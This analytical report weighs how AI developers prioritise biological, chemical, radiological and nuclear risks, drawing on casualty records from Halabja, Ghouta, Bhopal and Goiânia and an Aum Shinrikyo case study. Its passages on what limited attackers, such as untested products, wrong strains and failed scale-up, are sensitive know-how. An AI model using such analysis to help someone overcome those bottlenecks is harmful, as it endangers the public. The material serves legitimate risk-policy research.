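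A second premise is that biological attackers face fewer outside barriers. Anthropic relies on this in a footnote explaining why it dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its analysis. It states there that knowledge can speed up work on chemical and biological weapons much more, whereas access to materials holds back work on the other two. Its general criteria only imply this reason. The reason separates chemical and biological weapons from nuclear and radiological ones, but it doesn't justify ranking biological risk above chemical risk. Anthropic bases that ranking on severity and on its argument about repeated chemical attacks.

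The Johns Hopkins Center thought in 2024 that the barriers in biology were already falling. Machines can do a growing share of laboratory work, including machines researchers rent and operate remotely, and language models had shown some ability to direct them. The Center also noted that AI tools for biological design were advancing quickly, while comparable radiological and nuclear tools were not appearing at the same pace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is less certain. It treats biological and chemical risks together and says it is hard to judge how much material barriers still hold attackers back.

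The last premise is that testing takes scarce time and expertise. Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons more informally, but in both cases it expects that a few biological attempts could do more damage than many smaller attacks. If a company has only one team of specialists and can run only one good human trial, it should study the risk with the largest expected damage. The Johns Hopkins Center gives similar advice within biology, saying that organisations should start with the risks nobody could accept because their resources are limited.

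Mowshowitz agrees with the ranking, despite his complaint about undefined thresholds. He considers biology "by far the biggest of the four threats" and says he can accept OpenAI's demotion of nuclear and radiological weapons because priorities matter. Andy Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, would go further than current safeguards do. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), he calls for limiting access to models capable of advanced biological research to trusted researchers.

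A developer can give priority to biological risk and still guard against chemical risk. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. The drawback of a joint threshold is that if biological tests stand in for chemical ones, a developer can apply a chemical safeguard for years without finding out whether it was needed or whether it works.

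The severity argument also covers only one factor in expected harm. It shows that a successful biological attack could be far worse, but someone who fully accepts this can still think that chemical attacks are so much more likely to be tried, and to succeed, that they deserve a similar effort.

### More attention to chemical and radiological weapons

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works on biosecurity policy, come closest to that view. They are glad that companies take pandemics seriously, but think that the field has fixated on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglected terrorist groups, states and every other weapon. They want "a fundamental rebalancing" that also addresses the more probable threats.

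They argue that a model's results on pandemic viruses are a poor guide to what it could do for someone making a chemical weapon, an explosive or a biological agent that doesn't spread. This directly challenges OpenAI's use of biological tests as indicators for both biological and chemical weapons. Some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details on chemical or improvised explosive attacks. A developer could settle the question by running both sets of tests on the same models and seeing how closely the results match.

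The other part is about what attackers choose. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article in a counterterrorism journal, finds that terrorists have historically preferred technologies that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. If that continues, they'll use something simpler than a difficult pathogen. But the article also finds that many of the threats people expect from AI remain hypothetical, so it doesn't particularly support alarm about chemical risks either.

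In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026), defence analyst Ryan Brobst takes the argument from probability further. He wants AI companies to give conventional weapons similar importance to CBRN weapons, and to weigh a threat's probability as well as its magnitude. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and many attacks fail because the attackers are incompetent or badly organised. AI could help them fix these problems. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, in which he counts 5 deaths, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics.

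Brobst's argument only partly supports giving chemical and radiological weapons higher priority. He says it is important to reduce both threats, but observes that terrorist bombings have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack, and that no radiological terrorist attack has yet occurred. If priority depends on likelihood, conventional weapons come first. Anyone who wants more precaution for chemical weapons but not for conventional ones therefore needs another reason, perhaps that AI adds more to a chemical attack than to a shooting.

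AI can add little to an attack that is easy without it, which is a difficulty for the whole argument from ease. A model can at most double an attacker's chance of success if that chance is already 1 in 2, but a very good model could in principle raise a 1 in 1,000 chance a hundredfold. The case for precaution about chemical risks is strongest for attacks of moderate difficulty, where ordinary people tend to make mistakes that a patient adviser could correct. Easy attacks could still matter if AI encouraged more people to try them, but tests of a model's skill don't measure the number of attempts.

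More people agree that chemical weapons belong on the list of AI risks than agree that they deserve more effort. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, notes that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Its summary doesn't mention radiological or nuclear attacks.

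The case for applying the same precaution to radiological weapons is mainly an inference from data. Hersman and Nelson mention these weapons only as part of the CBRN list, and their specific examples are chemical weapons, explosives and non-contagious biological agents. Someone making the case would start with the cost of a clean-up and the radiological uplift that Gupta and colleagues found. The low expected death toll and the absence of any completed attack count against it. The argument reasonably supports testing radiological uplift more often, but it only weakly supports matching the safeguards on pandemic pathogens.

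### Nuclear risk as a matter for governments

Almost everyone agrees that a nuclear explosion would be catastrophic. The argument for leaving nuclear risk largely to governments is that they control what is needed to build a weapon.

Governments control the fissile material, so the attackers who could use technical help are mostly states or groups that a state supplies. A chatbot's refusal is a minor obstacle to them compared with inspections, sanctions and intelligence work.

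Governments also control much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons. A company can hire virologists to judge whether an answer about viruses is dangerous, but experts on nuclear weapon design often can't tell the company what they know. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes the risk hard for a private firm to assess alone. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, has assessed Anthropic's models for proliferation risk. Anthropic then worked with the agency and national laboratories to build a classifier that distinguishes worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones.

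This partnership is the best argument for the position, but it also shows its limit. The government had the secrets, but only the company could run the classifier on its own users' conversations. "A matter for governments" can sensibly mean that officials define and test the danger, but developers still have to do the blocking. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept this. OpenAI trains its models to refuse high-risk nuclear questions, and Anthropic says it is working with the Department of Energy to make sure it models nuclear risks properly.

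The arrangement works only if a government is willing to help and trusts the developer. A foreign company, or one that releases its weights publicly, may not find such a government, and once people run a model on their own computers, the developer can't filter its inputs and outputs with a classifier. Outsiders also can't check a classified test, so the public has to trust the result.

Hersman and Nelson would extend the partnership beyond nuclear weapons. They argue that companies lack classified intelligence about who is trying to do what, and that governments don't know as much as the companies about their models and suspicious users. They want joint teams with security clearances to work on the full range of threats. If they are right, the need for government help is a poor reason for treating nuclear weapons differently, because chemical and biological work needs it too.

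### What divides the four positions

Some of the disagreements are about facts:

- How many people can a chemical or radiological attack kill, and how often have attackers come close to that number?
- Do attackers find chemical weapons easier than biological ones, and do they change weapons when one proves too hard?
- Could a small group start a pandemic, or does the case for biology rest on natural outbreaks that no attacker could reproduce?
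- How much does an AI model add in each domain, and do biological tests predict chemical ability?
- Does control of fissile material still shut out everyone except states, and would a state gain anything important from AI?
- Where are the defences outside AI weakest?
- Can a private company lawfully and competently test for nuclear danger without government help?

Others are about values, and better data would narrow them without settling them:

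- When nobody has tested a risk properly, should the developer have to show that the model is safe, or should its critics have to show that it is dangerous?
- How much legitimate chemistry, medicine and nuclear science may a developer block to prevent an attack that will probably never happen?
- Are fifty deaths every few years as bad as a tiny chance of millions, if the expected number is the same, or does the larger disaster deserve extra weight?

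## Deaths from chemical and radiological attacks and accidents

The case for putting biological risk first assumes a limit on how many people a chemical or radiological attack can kill. History mostly supports this. States have killed thousands in a single chemical attack at worst, and small groups have usually killed a few people or nobody. But an accidental leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, also killed thousands. The limit is inferred only from past events, and a large enough release could exceed it.

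### What states have done with gas

Large-scale gas warfare began at Ypres, Belgium, on 22 April 1915, when German soldiers released chlorine upwind of French and Algerian troops who had no masks. The attack killed more than 1,000 people and wounded about 4,000, according to Fitzgerald's *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I* (2008). By the end of the war, gas had caused some 1.3 million casualties, about 90,000 of them fatal. Other estimates of the deaths range from about 85,000 (Swissinfo, *A century of chemical warfare*) to nearly 100,000 (UNODA, *Chemical Weapons*).

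The agreement between these totals suggests more precision than the underlying records support. 1914-1918-online's *Gas warfare* calls the casualty data "inherently inaccurate" and lists only four countries with dependable figures, whose dead and wounded add up to 496,000. More than half of the usual total therefore comes from countries with weaker records.

Even 100,000 gas deaths would be about 1 per cent of the 9 to 10 million people killed in the First World War. The OPCW (2020) estimates that armies released 124,200 tonnes of chemical agents, more than a tonne for every death. Protection improved quickly. British troops had treated hoods within three months of the gas attack at Ypres, and from 1916 they had a respirator that worked against most of the agents in use. Civilians near the front often had neither masks nor training. Officials counted about 5,200 civilian casualties, but Fitzgerald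 thinks the true number was much higher.

On 16 March 1988 the Iraqi air force bombed the Kurdish town of Halabja for hours, first with conventional weapons and then with gas. The civilians there had almost no protection, and displaced villagers had swollen the population to 60,000 or more. Human Rights Watch's *Genocide in Iraq* (1993) notes that most reports used Kurdish or Iranian estimates of 4,000 to 7,000 deaths. Interviews with survivors identified 3,200 of the dead by name, and Human Rights Watch is certain that the real toll was higher. Those figures imply that the attack killed about 5 to 12 per cent of the people in the town.

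Few of Iraq's other gas attacks killed nearly as many people. Human Rights Watch recorded forty on Kurdish targets between April 1987 and August 1988. In one, about a week after Halabja, aircraft bombed a temporary camp that held thousands of fighters and fleeing families, and a local commander believed as many as 28 people died. The Iraqi government killed far more Kurds by other means. Human Rights Watch estimates that its forces killed 50,000 to 100,000 people during the Anfal campaign of 1988, mostly after rounding them up.

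Iraq also used gas against Iran, but the death toll is much less certain. Nicholls's *Chemical weapons table* lists about 20,000 deaths, with a question mark beside the number.

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit two districts of Ghouta, an area of suburbs around Damascus. Human Rights Watch found that Syrian government forces were almost certainly responsible. The death tolls listed in Wikipedia's *Ghouta chemical attack* differ by a factor of six, from at least 281, according to French intelligence, to 1,729. AP reported at the time that the U.S. government put the number at 1,429, a preliminary figure that it expected to change.

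Human Rights Watch's *Attacks on Ghouta* (2013) explains why it was hard to count the deaths precisely. The two districts were 16 kilometres apart and had only small, badly supplied clinics, which many of the dead never reached. Local sources reported 103 deaths in one district and 734 in the other, a total of 837. Médecins Sans Frontières said three hospitals it supported treated about 3,600 people in the first three hours.

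Most chemical attacks in Syria killed far fewer people than the one in Ghouta. *Influence of Chlorinating Agents on the Formation of Stable Biomarkers in Hair*, a chemistry paper, cites an assessment by Schneider and Lütkefend that found 336 credible attacks, 89 per cent of them with chlorine. It gives totals of just over 180 direct deaths and more than 5,000 people who needed medical treatment. The death total must refer to the chlorine attacks alone, because Ghouta killed more people than that. On that reading, about 300 chlorine attacks killed fewer than one person each on average, even though the attackers had helicopters.

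### What small groups have done

Insurgents in Iraq combined chlorine with truck bombs in 2006 and 2007. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, a historical review, counts 15 attacks that killed 115 people and injured more than 850. The explosions, rather than the chlorine, caused at least some of those deaths. *Iraq* (2007), by the risk-intelligence company RANE, attributes the deaths in three bombings on 16 March 2007, and in similar attacks earlier that year, to the explosions. The gas in the March bombings made at least 350 civilians ill. *Database of terrorist attacks and related events* (Johnston, 2017) attributes most or all of the deaths in a February 2007 bombing at Taji to the blast, and most of the injuries to the fumes.

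Researchers have built databases from public sources to measure how often groups attempt chemical or radiological attacks and how often they kill anyone. Binder and Ackerman (2021), in *Pick Your POICN*, introduced Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), a database of 517 events from 1990 to 2017. They criticised most scholarship on CBRN terrorism for relying on theory or a handful of famous cases. POICN includes ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots", according to *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, a project page from START, the University of Maryland centre that runs the database.

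The current version of the database runs to 2024 and contains 593 events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 65 of these in which the agent itself is known to have killed someone. That is 23 per cent of the 284, although the report gives the share as 31.3 per cent. Public sources don't give enough information to count the deaths in another 28 attacks, and the share would rise to 33 per cent if all of them were fatal.

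Over 35 years, the CBRN effects of attacks are known to have killed 546 people worldwide, or about 16 a year. Attacks known to have killed anyone killed an average of about eight people each. At least 5,845 people were injured. Attackers used chemicals in 83.5 per cent of cases and biological agents in 9.9 per cent. Even the lowest estimate of deaths at Halabja is about six times the total for all these attacks.

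*Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* used a different database, the Global Terrorism Database, and found a higher total of 930 deaths in 390 incidents from 1970 to 2018. Chemical attacks caused 921 of those deaths. The study also covers an earlier period, and it may include people killed by the explosives in chlorine bombings, whom Binder's figure leaves out. Both totals are small for a category of terrorism over several decades.

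The attacks cluster around a few organisations. Binder finds three surges: one in the early 1990s by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which used sarin, one in 2007 by al-Qaeda in Iraq, and one between 2014 and 2017 by its successor, Islamic State. At least 43 per cent of the attacks took place amid an active insurgency. Binder thinks researchers are wrong to group insurgents with terrorists, since insurgent groups often have more resources and a more stable place to work. He also thinks their chemical attacks have become more sophisticated over the past 40 years. However, the total number of events has generally fallen since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten.

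This pattern fits poorly with safeguards designed around a lone novice. An insurgent group that controls territory can try repeatedly and learn from its failures, and it may already have members with useful skills.

Some attackers change weapons when one proves too hard. Binder found 32 CBRN plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, and at least 12 of these led to a conventional plot. A couple in Britain, for example, planned to use ricin before moving on to a bomb. Nobody knows how many successful bombers first considered a chemical attack, because there is little reason to record it.

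The ideological database also leaves out most ordinary crime, which includes some of the deadliest cases. In a separate database of individual attackers, Binder identifies 12 who each killed five or more people in an attack, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education. Chemistry help from a chatbot would probably have made little difference to attackers who managed this without much training.

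### Why the toll has stayed limited

Chemical weapons work by dose. Let *M* be the amount of agent released, *d* the dose that kills one person, and *e* the share of the release that ends up as fatal doses in separate people. Then

deaths = *e* × *M* / *d*.

A calculation that stops at *M* / *d* can make a small quantity look capable of killing a city. But *e* is normally very small. Most of the agent drifts past people, lands on the ground or reaches them too diluted to kill, and some goes to people who have already received a fatal dose. The First World War average of more than a tonne per death is what a small *e* looks like in practice. (Masks are part of the reason, so the average would be a poor forecast for a surprise attack on civilians.)

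No quantity in the formula grows after the release. To kill twice as many people under the same conditions, the attacker needs roughly twice as much agent and twice as many people within its reach. This rule doesn't apply to a contagious pathogen, because each infected person can infect others. An AI-designed molecule that was more toxic than existing agents would reduce *d*, but each person killed would still have to receive a dose of the released agent.

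*Epidemiological findings of major chemical attacks in the Syrian war* reports that sarin lasts no more than four to eight days in the environment. People who escape the area or put on a mask are then at little risk, and they can't pass the harm on to others.

This explains why there is a limit but not how high it is for a small group. Halabja suggests that a state with an air force can kill thousands in an afternoon, while the groups in Binder's database have usually killed nobody. Binder observes that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. If a lack of skill has held them back, an AI model could help a group move from a few deaths towards dozens or hundreds. If they mainly lacked large amounts of agent and a way to deliver it, a model would help much less. The historical record can't show which explanation is right, because the states that killed thousands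 had the skills, the factories and the aircraft.

The record also comes almost entirely from attackers who had no AI help. It is good evidence about dilution and dose, which AI doesn't change, but weaker evidence about how often future attackers will make basic mistakes.

### What Bhopal does to the argument

On the night of 2 to 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate and other toxic gases leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal and drifted over a crowded working-class neighbourhood, whose residents received no warning. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure*, a study of children whose mothers survived the leak, estimates that the gas spread about 7 kilometres from the plant and exposed more than half a million people.

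Estimates of the Bhopal death toll vary even more than those for Ghouta. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* gives more than 3,800 deaths, and *A screening tool to prioritize public health risk* gives 2,500 to 6,000. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* gives up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and a reported 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The study of survivors' children gives up to 30,000.

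The estimates differ partly because some cover only the first days and others include deaths from illness years later. The long-term figures are especially uncertain because nobody measured people's exposure at the time or set up a structured programme to follow their health. Many residents also fled when the plant restarted to burn the remaining gas and never came back.

On any of these estimates, Bhopal killed far more people than any chemical attack by a non-state group. It disproves the strong claim that a chemical release can kill thousands only if an army carries it out. It is still consistent with the formula, because the factory supplied a very large *M*, people were asleep nearby, and they stayed in the cloud because they had no warning.

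Some large industrial leaks cause few or no deaths. After a chemical accident at Seveso, Italy, in 1976, the authorities evacuated more than 5,700 residents and placed 220,000 people under medical surveillance. *A screening tool to prioritize public health risk* lists hundreds of skin injuries from the accident but no human deaths.

Bhopal gives AI developers less reason to be reassured about how much harm a chemical release could do, but it doesn't show that an attack on that scale would be easy. An attacker who caused a similar release would not need to make a chemical weapon, so safeguards that only block questions about making one could miss the danger. The people who store hazardous chemicals and the officials who decide how close anyone may live to them would have more influence over the death toll than AI developers.

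### The radiological record

Radiological attacks have killed far fewer people than chemical ones. In Binder's data, 9.6 per cent of all events involved radiological material, but attacks and attempted attacks made up 1.7 per cent, and the last was in 2009. None of the radiological events recorded up to 2020 killed anyone. Brobst states that no radiological terrorist attack has yet occurred, using a stricter definition than the database, which includes failed attempts. There has been no mass-casualty attack under either definition.

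The best-documented accident of this kind happened in Goiânia, Brazil. In September 1987 scrap collectors removed the radioactive source from a radiotherapy machine in an abandoned clinic and sold it to a dealer. People took home pieces of the glowing blue material inside, and about two weeks passed before anyone identified it. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1988 report, four people died and 249 were contaminated. Officials screened about 112,000 people and demolished several houses.

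Goiânia is useful evidence because the exposure was close and prolonged. Some victims handled the material or put it on their skin, and a child ate with it on her hands. Most people near a dirty bomb would have much less contact with its contents and would know within hours that something was wrong. But the accident involved a single source and no explosion, so its four deaths are not an upper limit for a dirty bomb.

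Radioactive material concentrated in one place can give a few people a dangerous dose, but when an attacker spreads it over a larger area, each person tends to receive less. Evacuation reduces the dose further. Both effects are consistent with the NRC's expectation of few or no deaths.

The *National Planning Scenarios*, an official US planning exercise from the mid-2000s, assumed a much more destructive radiological attack, with truck bombs in several cities and about 180 deaths, 270 injuries and 20,000 contaminated people at each site. The death toll is high mainly because a large truck bomb kills people with or without radioactive material. The contamination would cover dozens of city blocks and take months or years to clean up.

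A nuclear reactor contains far more radioactive material than a stolen medical source, and a reactor accident is the closest radiological parallel to Bhopal. *The Risk Implications of Globalisation* cites an International Atomic Energy Agency estimate of 4,056 deaths from the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which also forced 300,000 people to leave their homes. Most of those are projected cancer deaths that nobody can identify individually, and other estimates are higher. Chernobyl shows that a radiological release can kill thousands, but it is weak evidence of how much harm someone could do with a dirty bomb.

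### If money, evacuation and fear also count

The table below applies three of the harm floors that governments and companies use to the casualties alone.

| Event | California: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | UK: more than 1,000 deaths | OpenAI: thousands of deaths or grave injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halabja, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Yes | Only on the highest estimates | Depends how many survivors had grave injuries |
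| Iraqi chlorine bombings, 16 March 2007 | Probably, if enough of the illness was serious | No | No |
| Goiânia, 1987 | No | No | No |

The minimum of 100 casualties that Gupta and colleagues set for their attack scenarios is also easier to reach than a minimum of 100 deaths, because casualties include the injured. The Iraqi bombings would pass it with only six deaths.

Counting economic damage as well as deaths changes the assessment of radiological weapons most. Sarin breaks down within days, but some radioactive materials can keep buildings and land unusable for years. At Goiânia, the authorities screened about 450 people for every one they found to be contaminated, and buyers elsewhere in Brazil shunned goods from the region. An attack that killed nobody could still close part of a city, stop businesses there from operating and leave thousands of people unwilling to return home.

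Legal and company thresholds imply rough exchange rates between money and casualties. California treats 50 deaths or serious injuries as comparable to $1 billion in damage, or $20 million per casualty. OpenAI's thresholds of "thousands" of casualties and "hundreds of billions" of dollars imply something nearer to $100 million per casualty. A dirty bomb that killed nobody but cost $5 billion to clean up would be equivalent to 250 casualties at California's rate and about 50 at OpenAI's. The cleanup cost would be five times California's damage threshold but a small fraction of OpenAI's.

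Fear is harder to include in an estimate of harm. RANE thought it was extremely difficult to cause mass casualties with chlorine truck bombs, but that they were becoming more popular with insurgents because of the fear they created. A weapon that kills few people can still suit attackers who want to cause panic. Fear also depends on how officials and the press respond, so an AI developer can't estimate it from the weapon's properties alone. Clear public advice after an attack might reduce fear more than a stronger AI safeguard would.

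Including these other harms strengthens the case for some radiological precautions and could make a dirty bomb a higher priority than many chemical attacks. A pandemic would still be worse than either, because it also closes businesses, frightens people and keeps them at home, and does so across whole countries. COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars, hundreds of times the clean-up bill in the $5 billion example.

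## Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological programmes compared

The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that used sarin in the 1990s, paid for both chemical and biological weapons from the same funds. Comparing the cult's two programmes therefore shows the difference between the weapons more clearly than comparing the attacks of two different groups. Aum's chemical attacks killed 23 people, while its biological attacks caused no known deaths.

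The most detailed account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The team interviewed members and former members, some of them on death row. The prison interviews lasted an hour at most, and the authorities allowed no recordings. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, declined to talk, so the study's account of his failures comes largely from colleagues, including the chemist who competed with him for Asahara's favour.

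### The people and the money

Shoko Asahara started Aum Shinrikyo in 1984 as a yoga school. By the end of 1989 it had about 4,000 members, of whom 390 had cut ties with their families and handed over their property. By then senior members had murdered a follower who wanted to leave, a lawyer who represented members' families, and the lawyer's wife and baby son. In February 1990 Asahara and other leaders stood for parliament. He won 1,783 votes, decided that the public wasn't worth saving, and told his deputies to obtain a biological weapon.

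The cult had 20,000 to 40,000 members worldwide at its peak and a net worth of about $1.5 billion in March 1995, according to a University of Pittsburgh lecture that cites earlier work by Olson.

A handful of science graduates in the leadership did most of the weapons work. Hideo Murai, who had studied astrophysics, directed much of it. Endo had studied virology as a graduate student, and Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a young doctor, helped with both programmes. Rank depended on religious standing and loyalty to Asahara, so Endo outranked Tsuchiya even though Tsuchiya was by most accounts the better scientist.

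Both programmes had good facilities. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper on bioweapons risk, describes a 200-square-metre biological laboratory with an electron microscope and a large scientific library. The cult also built a chemical plant, Satyan 7, to make sarin by the tonne. According to Danzig and colleagues, the United Nations later estimated that the building and its contents cost $30 million, about 2 per cent of the cult's reported wealth, and some 100 members eventually worked on it.

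Japan's Ministry of Justice, summarising the crimes for which courts convicted Asahara, says the cult had almost finished the plant and had started running it. Danzig and colleagues changed their view after their first edition and, following more interviews, concluded that the plant never produced sarin. All the sarin that killed people was made in laboratories.

### The two records

The chronology below follows Danzig and colleagues, with the current death tolls.

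| Year | Biological programme | Chemical programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 20 to 40 releases of what the cult believed was botulinum toxin; no known harm | Early work at a rural site, abandoned after police arrested three officials over a land purchase |
| 1993 | Anthrax releases from a Tokyo building and from trucks; no known illness | First laboratory sarin; two failed attempts to kill a rival religious leader |
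| 1994 | Failed attempt to poison a lawyer | Sarin attack in Matsumoto kills 8; an attack with the nerve agent VX kills 1 |
| 1995 | Failed release at a Tokyo subway station on 15 March | Sarin attack on the subway on 20 March kills 14; later cyanide attempts kill nobody |

The targets in 1990 included two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Asahara told followers to escape the coming disaster by attending a retreat on a distant island, and about 1,000 people went, but nobody in Tokyo noticed an attack.

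People noticed the anthrax release in the Kameido district in the summer of 1993 only as a bad smell. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* records 41 complaints to the local environmental health office on 30 June and 118 the next day. The cult refused officials' request to inspect the building. The officials took air samples outside and found no obvious danger to health.

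On the night of 27 June 1994, cult members released sarin near judges' housing in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. They wanted to kill the judges, who were about to rule in a property dispute. The breeze carried the sarin towards neighbouring flats, and the judges survived. The police suspected a local resident who had weedkiller at home. The Ministry of Justice gives a toll of eight dead and about 140 injured. Older accounts, such as Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, give seven dead because the eighth victim died in 2008.

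Aum prepared the Tokyo attack in a hurry. At the start of 1995, newspapers reported that investigators had found traces of sarin by-products near the cult's compound, and the leaders ordered members to destroy their stocks. In March the leaders learned that the police were about to raid the cult. Asahara ordered an attack to stop the raid, and members made a new batch of sarin in about two days from a leftover ingredient. It was roughly half as potent as the sarin they had used in Matsumoto. Five members released it on five rush-hour trains.

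The Ministry of Justice counts 13 people killed and more than 5,800 injured, plus another victim who died in March 2020 after 25 years of illness. That brings the total killed in the two sarin attacks to 22. The injury total covers everyone whom the government recognised for compensation, but Danzig and colleagues think that only a few hundred people had serious physical injuries. Some survivors still had memory and coordination problems more than seven years later.

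Tokyo easily passes California's harm floor, but it falls far short of the UK's and probably also of OpenAI's.

Most of the chemical attacks failed too. Nakagawa listed twelve for the researchers, counting a series against the same target as one, and only three killed anyone.

### Why chemistry went further

Part of the explanation is who was in charge. Tsuchiya was good at his job, and Endo was a virologist trying to work with bacteria. Danzig and colleagues accept that this mattered but think more general differences mattered more.

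The study distinguishes knowledge available in books from knowledge that comes only with practice. Tsuchiya learned most of what he needed from published papers, and his ordinary training let him apply it. He made a small amount of sarin within about a month of setting up his equipment, then went on to other nerve agents and illegal drugs. Endo also read the literature, but his work needed practical experience that he didn't have, and switching from one organism to another meant more or less starting again. The study compares this practical skill to playing a sport or speaking a foreign language. At the launch of the study's first edition, Danzig said that biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a trained chemist can "follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

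Chemists could also find out quickly whether they had succeeded. According to the study, a chemical agent's purity and strength can be measured in about an hour, but testing a biological agent takes much longer and often requires animals. During an attempted sarin attack in December 1993, the truck caught fire and one of the attackers nearly died of poisoning, which convinced many in the cult that the sarin worked. In the botulinum programme, a member fell into a tank and almost drowned but showed no sign of poisoning. This strongly suggested that the product didn't work, but Nakagawa felt he couldn't be sure because a few of the thousands of mice he tested it on had died.

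Errors in biology could therefore go uncorrected for years. The cult released an anthrax strain that vets use to vaccinate animals, and *Anthrax revisited* (2023) blames the attacks' failure on the choice of strain. According to two insiders, members knew it was a vaccine strain but believed that Endo had made it deadly. He once invited Fumihiro Joyu, a senior member trained in telecommunications, to look through a microscope at what he presented as proof. When the attacks failed, Endo blamed the sprayers and others blamed the bacteria. Nobody outside the circle could give a second opinion, and Endo was too senior for his colleagues to overrule easily.

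The chemists also had easier access to materials. The cult could buy chemicals through front companies, but it didn't dare order a dangerous strain of anthrax in case someone traced the purchase.

Chemistry is a matter of following recipes only at laboratory scale, though. Satyan 7 failed for reasons that look similar to Endo's: nobody in charge had the practical experience, and the cult tried to run a laboratory procedure at factory scale without redesigning it. A lack of hands-on skill seems to have limited the chemists too, but only after they had made enough sarin to kill people.

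### What one case can support

Danzig and colleagues conclude that chemical weapons are easier than biological ones for a group that wants to kill large numbers of people. As a rule of thumb, they say a conventional bomb takes days, a chemical weapon weeks, a biological weapon months and a nuclear weapon years. On this evidence, chemical weapons are the more immediate danger. Aum also had nuclear ambitions and looked into mining uranium in Western Australia, but nothing came of it.

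But if chemistry was easy for Aum, an AI model would have had less to add. Tsuchiya managed with a university library, and a model might have saved him some reading. A model could matter much more to a group with no trained chemist, or to one trying to build a production plant, but Aum's case provides no evidence about the first kind of group and only a little about the second.

The same facts can support the opposite priority. If Aum's biologists failed because they lacked expertise, and a model can supply expertise, then AI would help most with biological weapons, which can do the most damage. The best support for this view is a finding that Danzig and colleagues published ten years before ChatGPT. Aum's leaders kept the work among trusted insiders, which protected the secret but cut them off from people who knew more. A terrorist group can't openly recruit a microbiologist, but it could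 ask a chatbot for the second opinion that Aum never had.

How much a model would have helped depends on what kind of expertise the cult lacked. A model could have told the cult to check its product before making more of it. It couldn't have given Endo hands-on laboratory skill, at least not directly. A professor the researchers consulted recalled that a skilled colleague had needed six months at a leading laboratory to learn one technique that Endo may have attempted. A model also couldn't have supplied a dangerous strain.

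Aum also ignored good advice. The man who built the first sarin truck warned Murai that it would catch fire, and Murai told him to carry on. Tsuchiya protested about a poor production method and was scolded. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, put much of the blame for Aum's failures on fantastical thinking, ideology and capricious leaders. A better-informed Aum would still have been led by Asahara, but a more disciplined group might get much more out of the same advice.

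Nehorayoff and colleagues also argue that even rich groups face many obstacles in this kind of engineering. Aum had perhaps $1.5 billion, a $30 million plant and years of police inattention, and its two big chemical attacks killed 22 people. People who favour less precaution for chemical weapons than for biological ones can reasonably cite that death toll.

Danzig and colleagues think the subway attack would have killed many more people if the cult had kept its purer sarin instead of destroying it, or had spread what it had more effectively, so the actual death toll may understate what the cult could have done. Nakagawa believed that mass production was only a few years away. His timetable deserves some doubt, because he was predicting something that never happened and Satyan 7 was in a bad state when work there stopped. The point about the destroyed sarin is stronger, because the cult had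 already made it. Aum also kept trying after repeated failures, as Bleek notes in *CNS Issue Brief*. Its sarin attacks failed three times before Matsumoto, and it built a better truck in between.

Aum's failed biological attacks are weaker evidence of a low success rate than their number makes them seem. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (2025), a paper about another cult, counts ten failed attempts by Aum to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin. Ten independent failures would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate above about 26 per cent (because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). But these failures weren't independent, because if the product is harmless, every release of it fails. Counting two trials, one for each agent, is more realistic, and two failures rule out only success rates above about 78 per cent (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

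The chemical evidence comes from a single programme with one talented chemist, Tsuchiya. If he had been a bacteriologist and Endo a mediocre chemist, the results might have been quite different, but we cannot tell from the record how different. Researchers rely on Aum mainly because they have so few other cases. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, found no other group that had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents.

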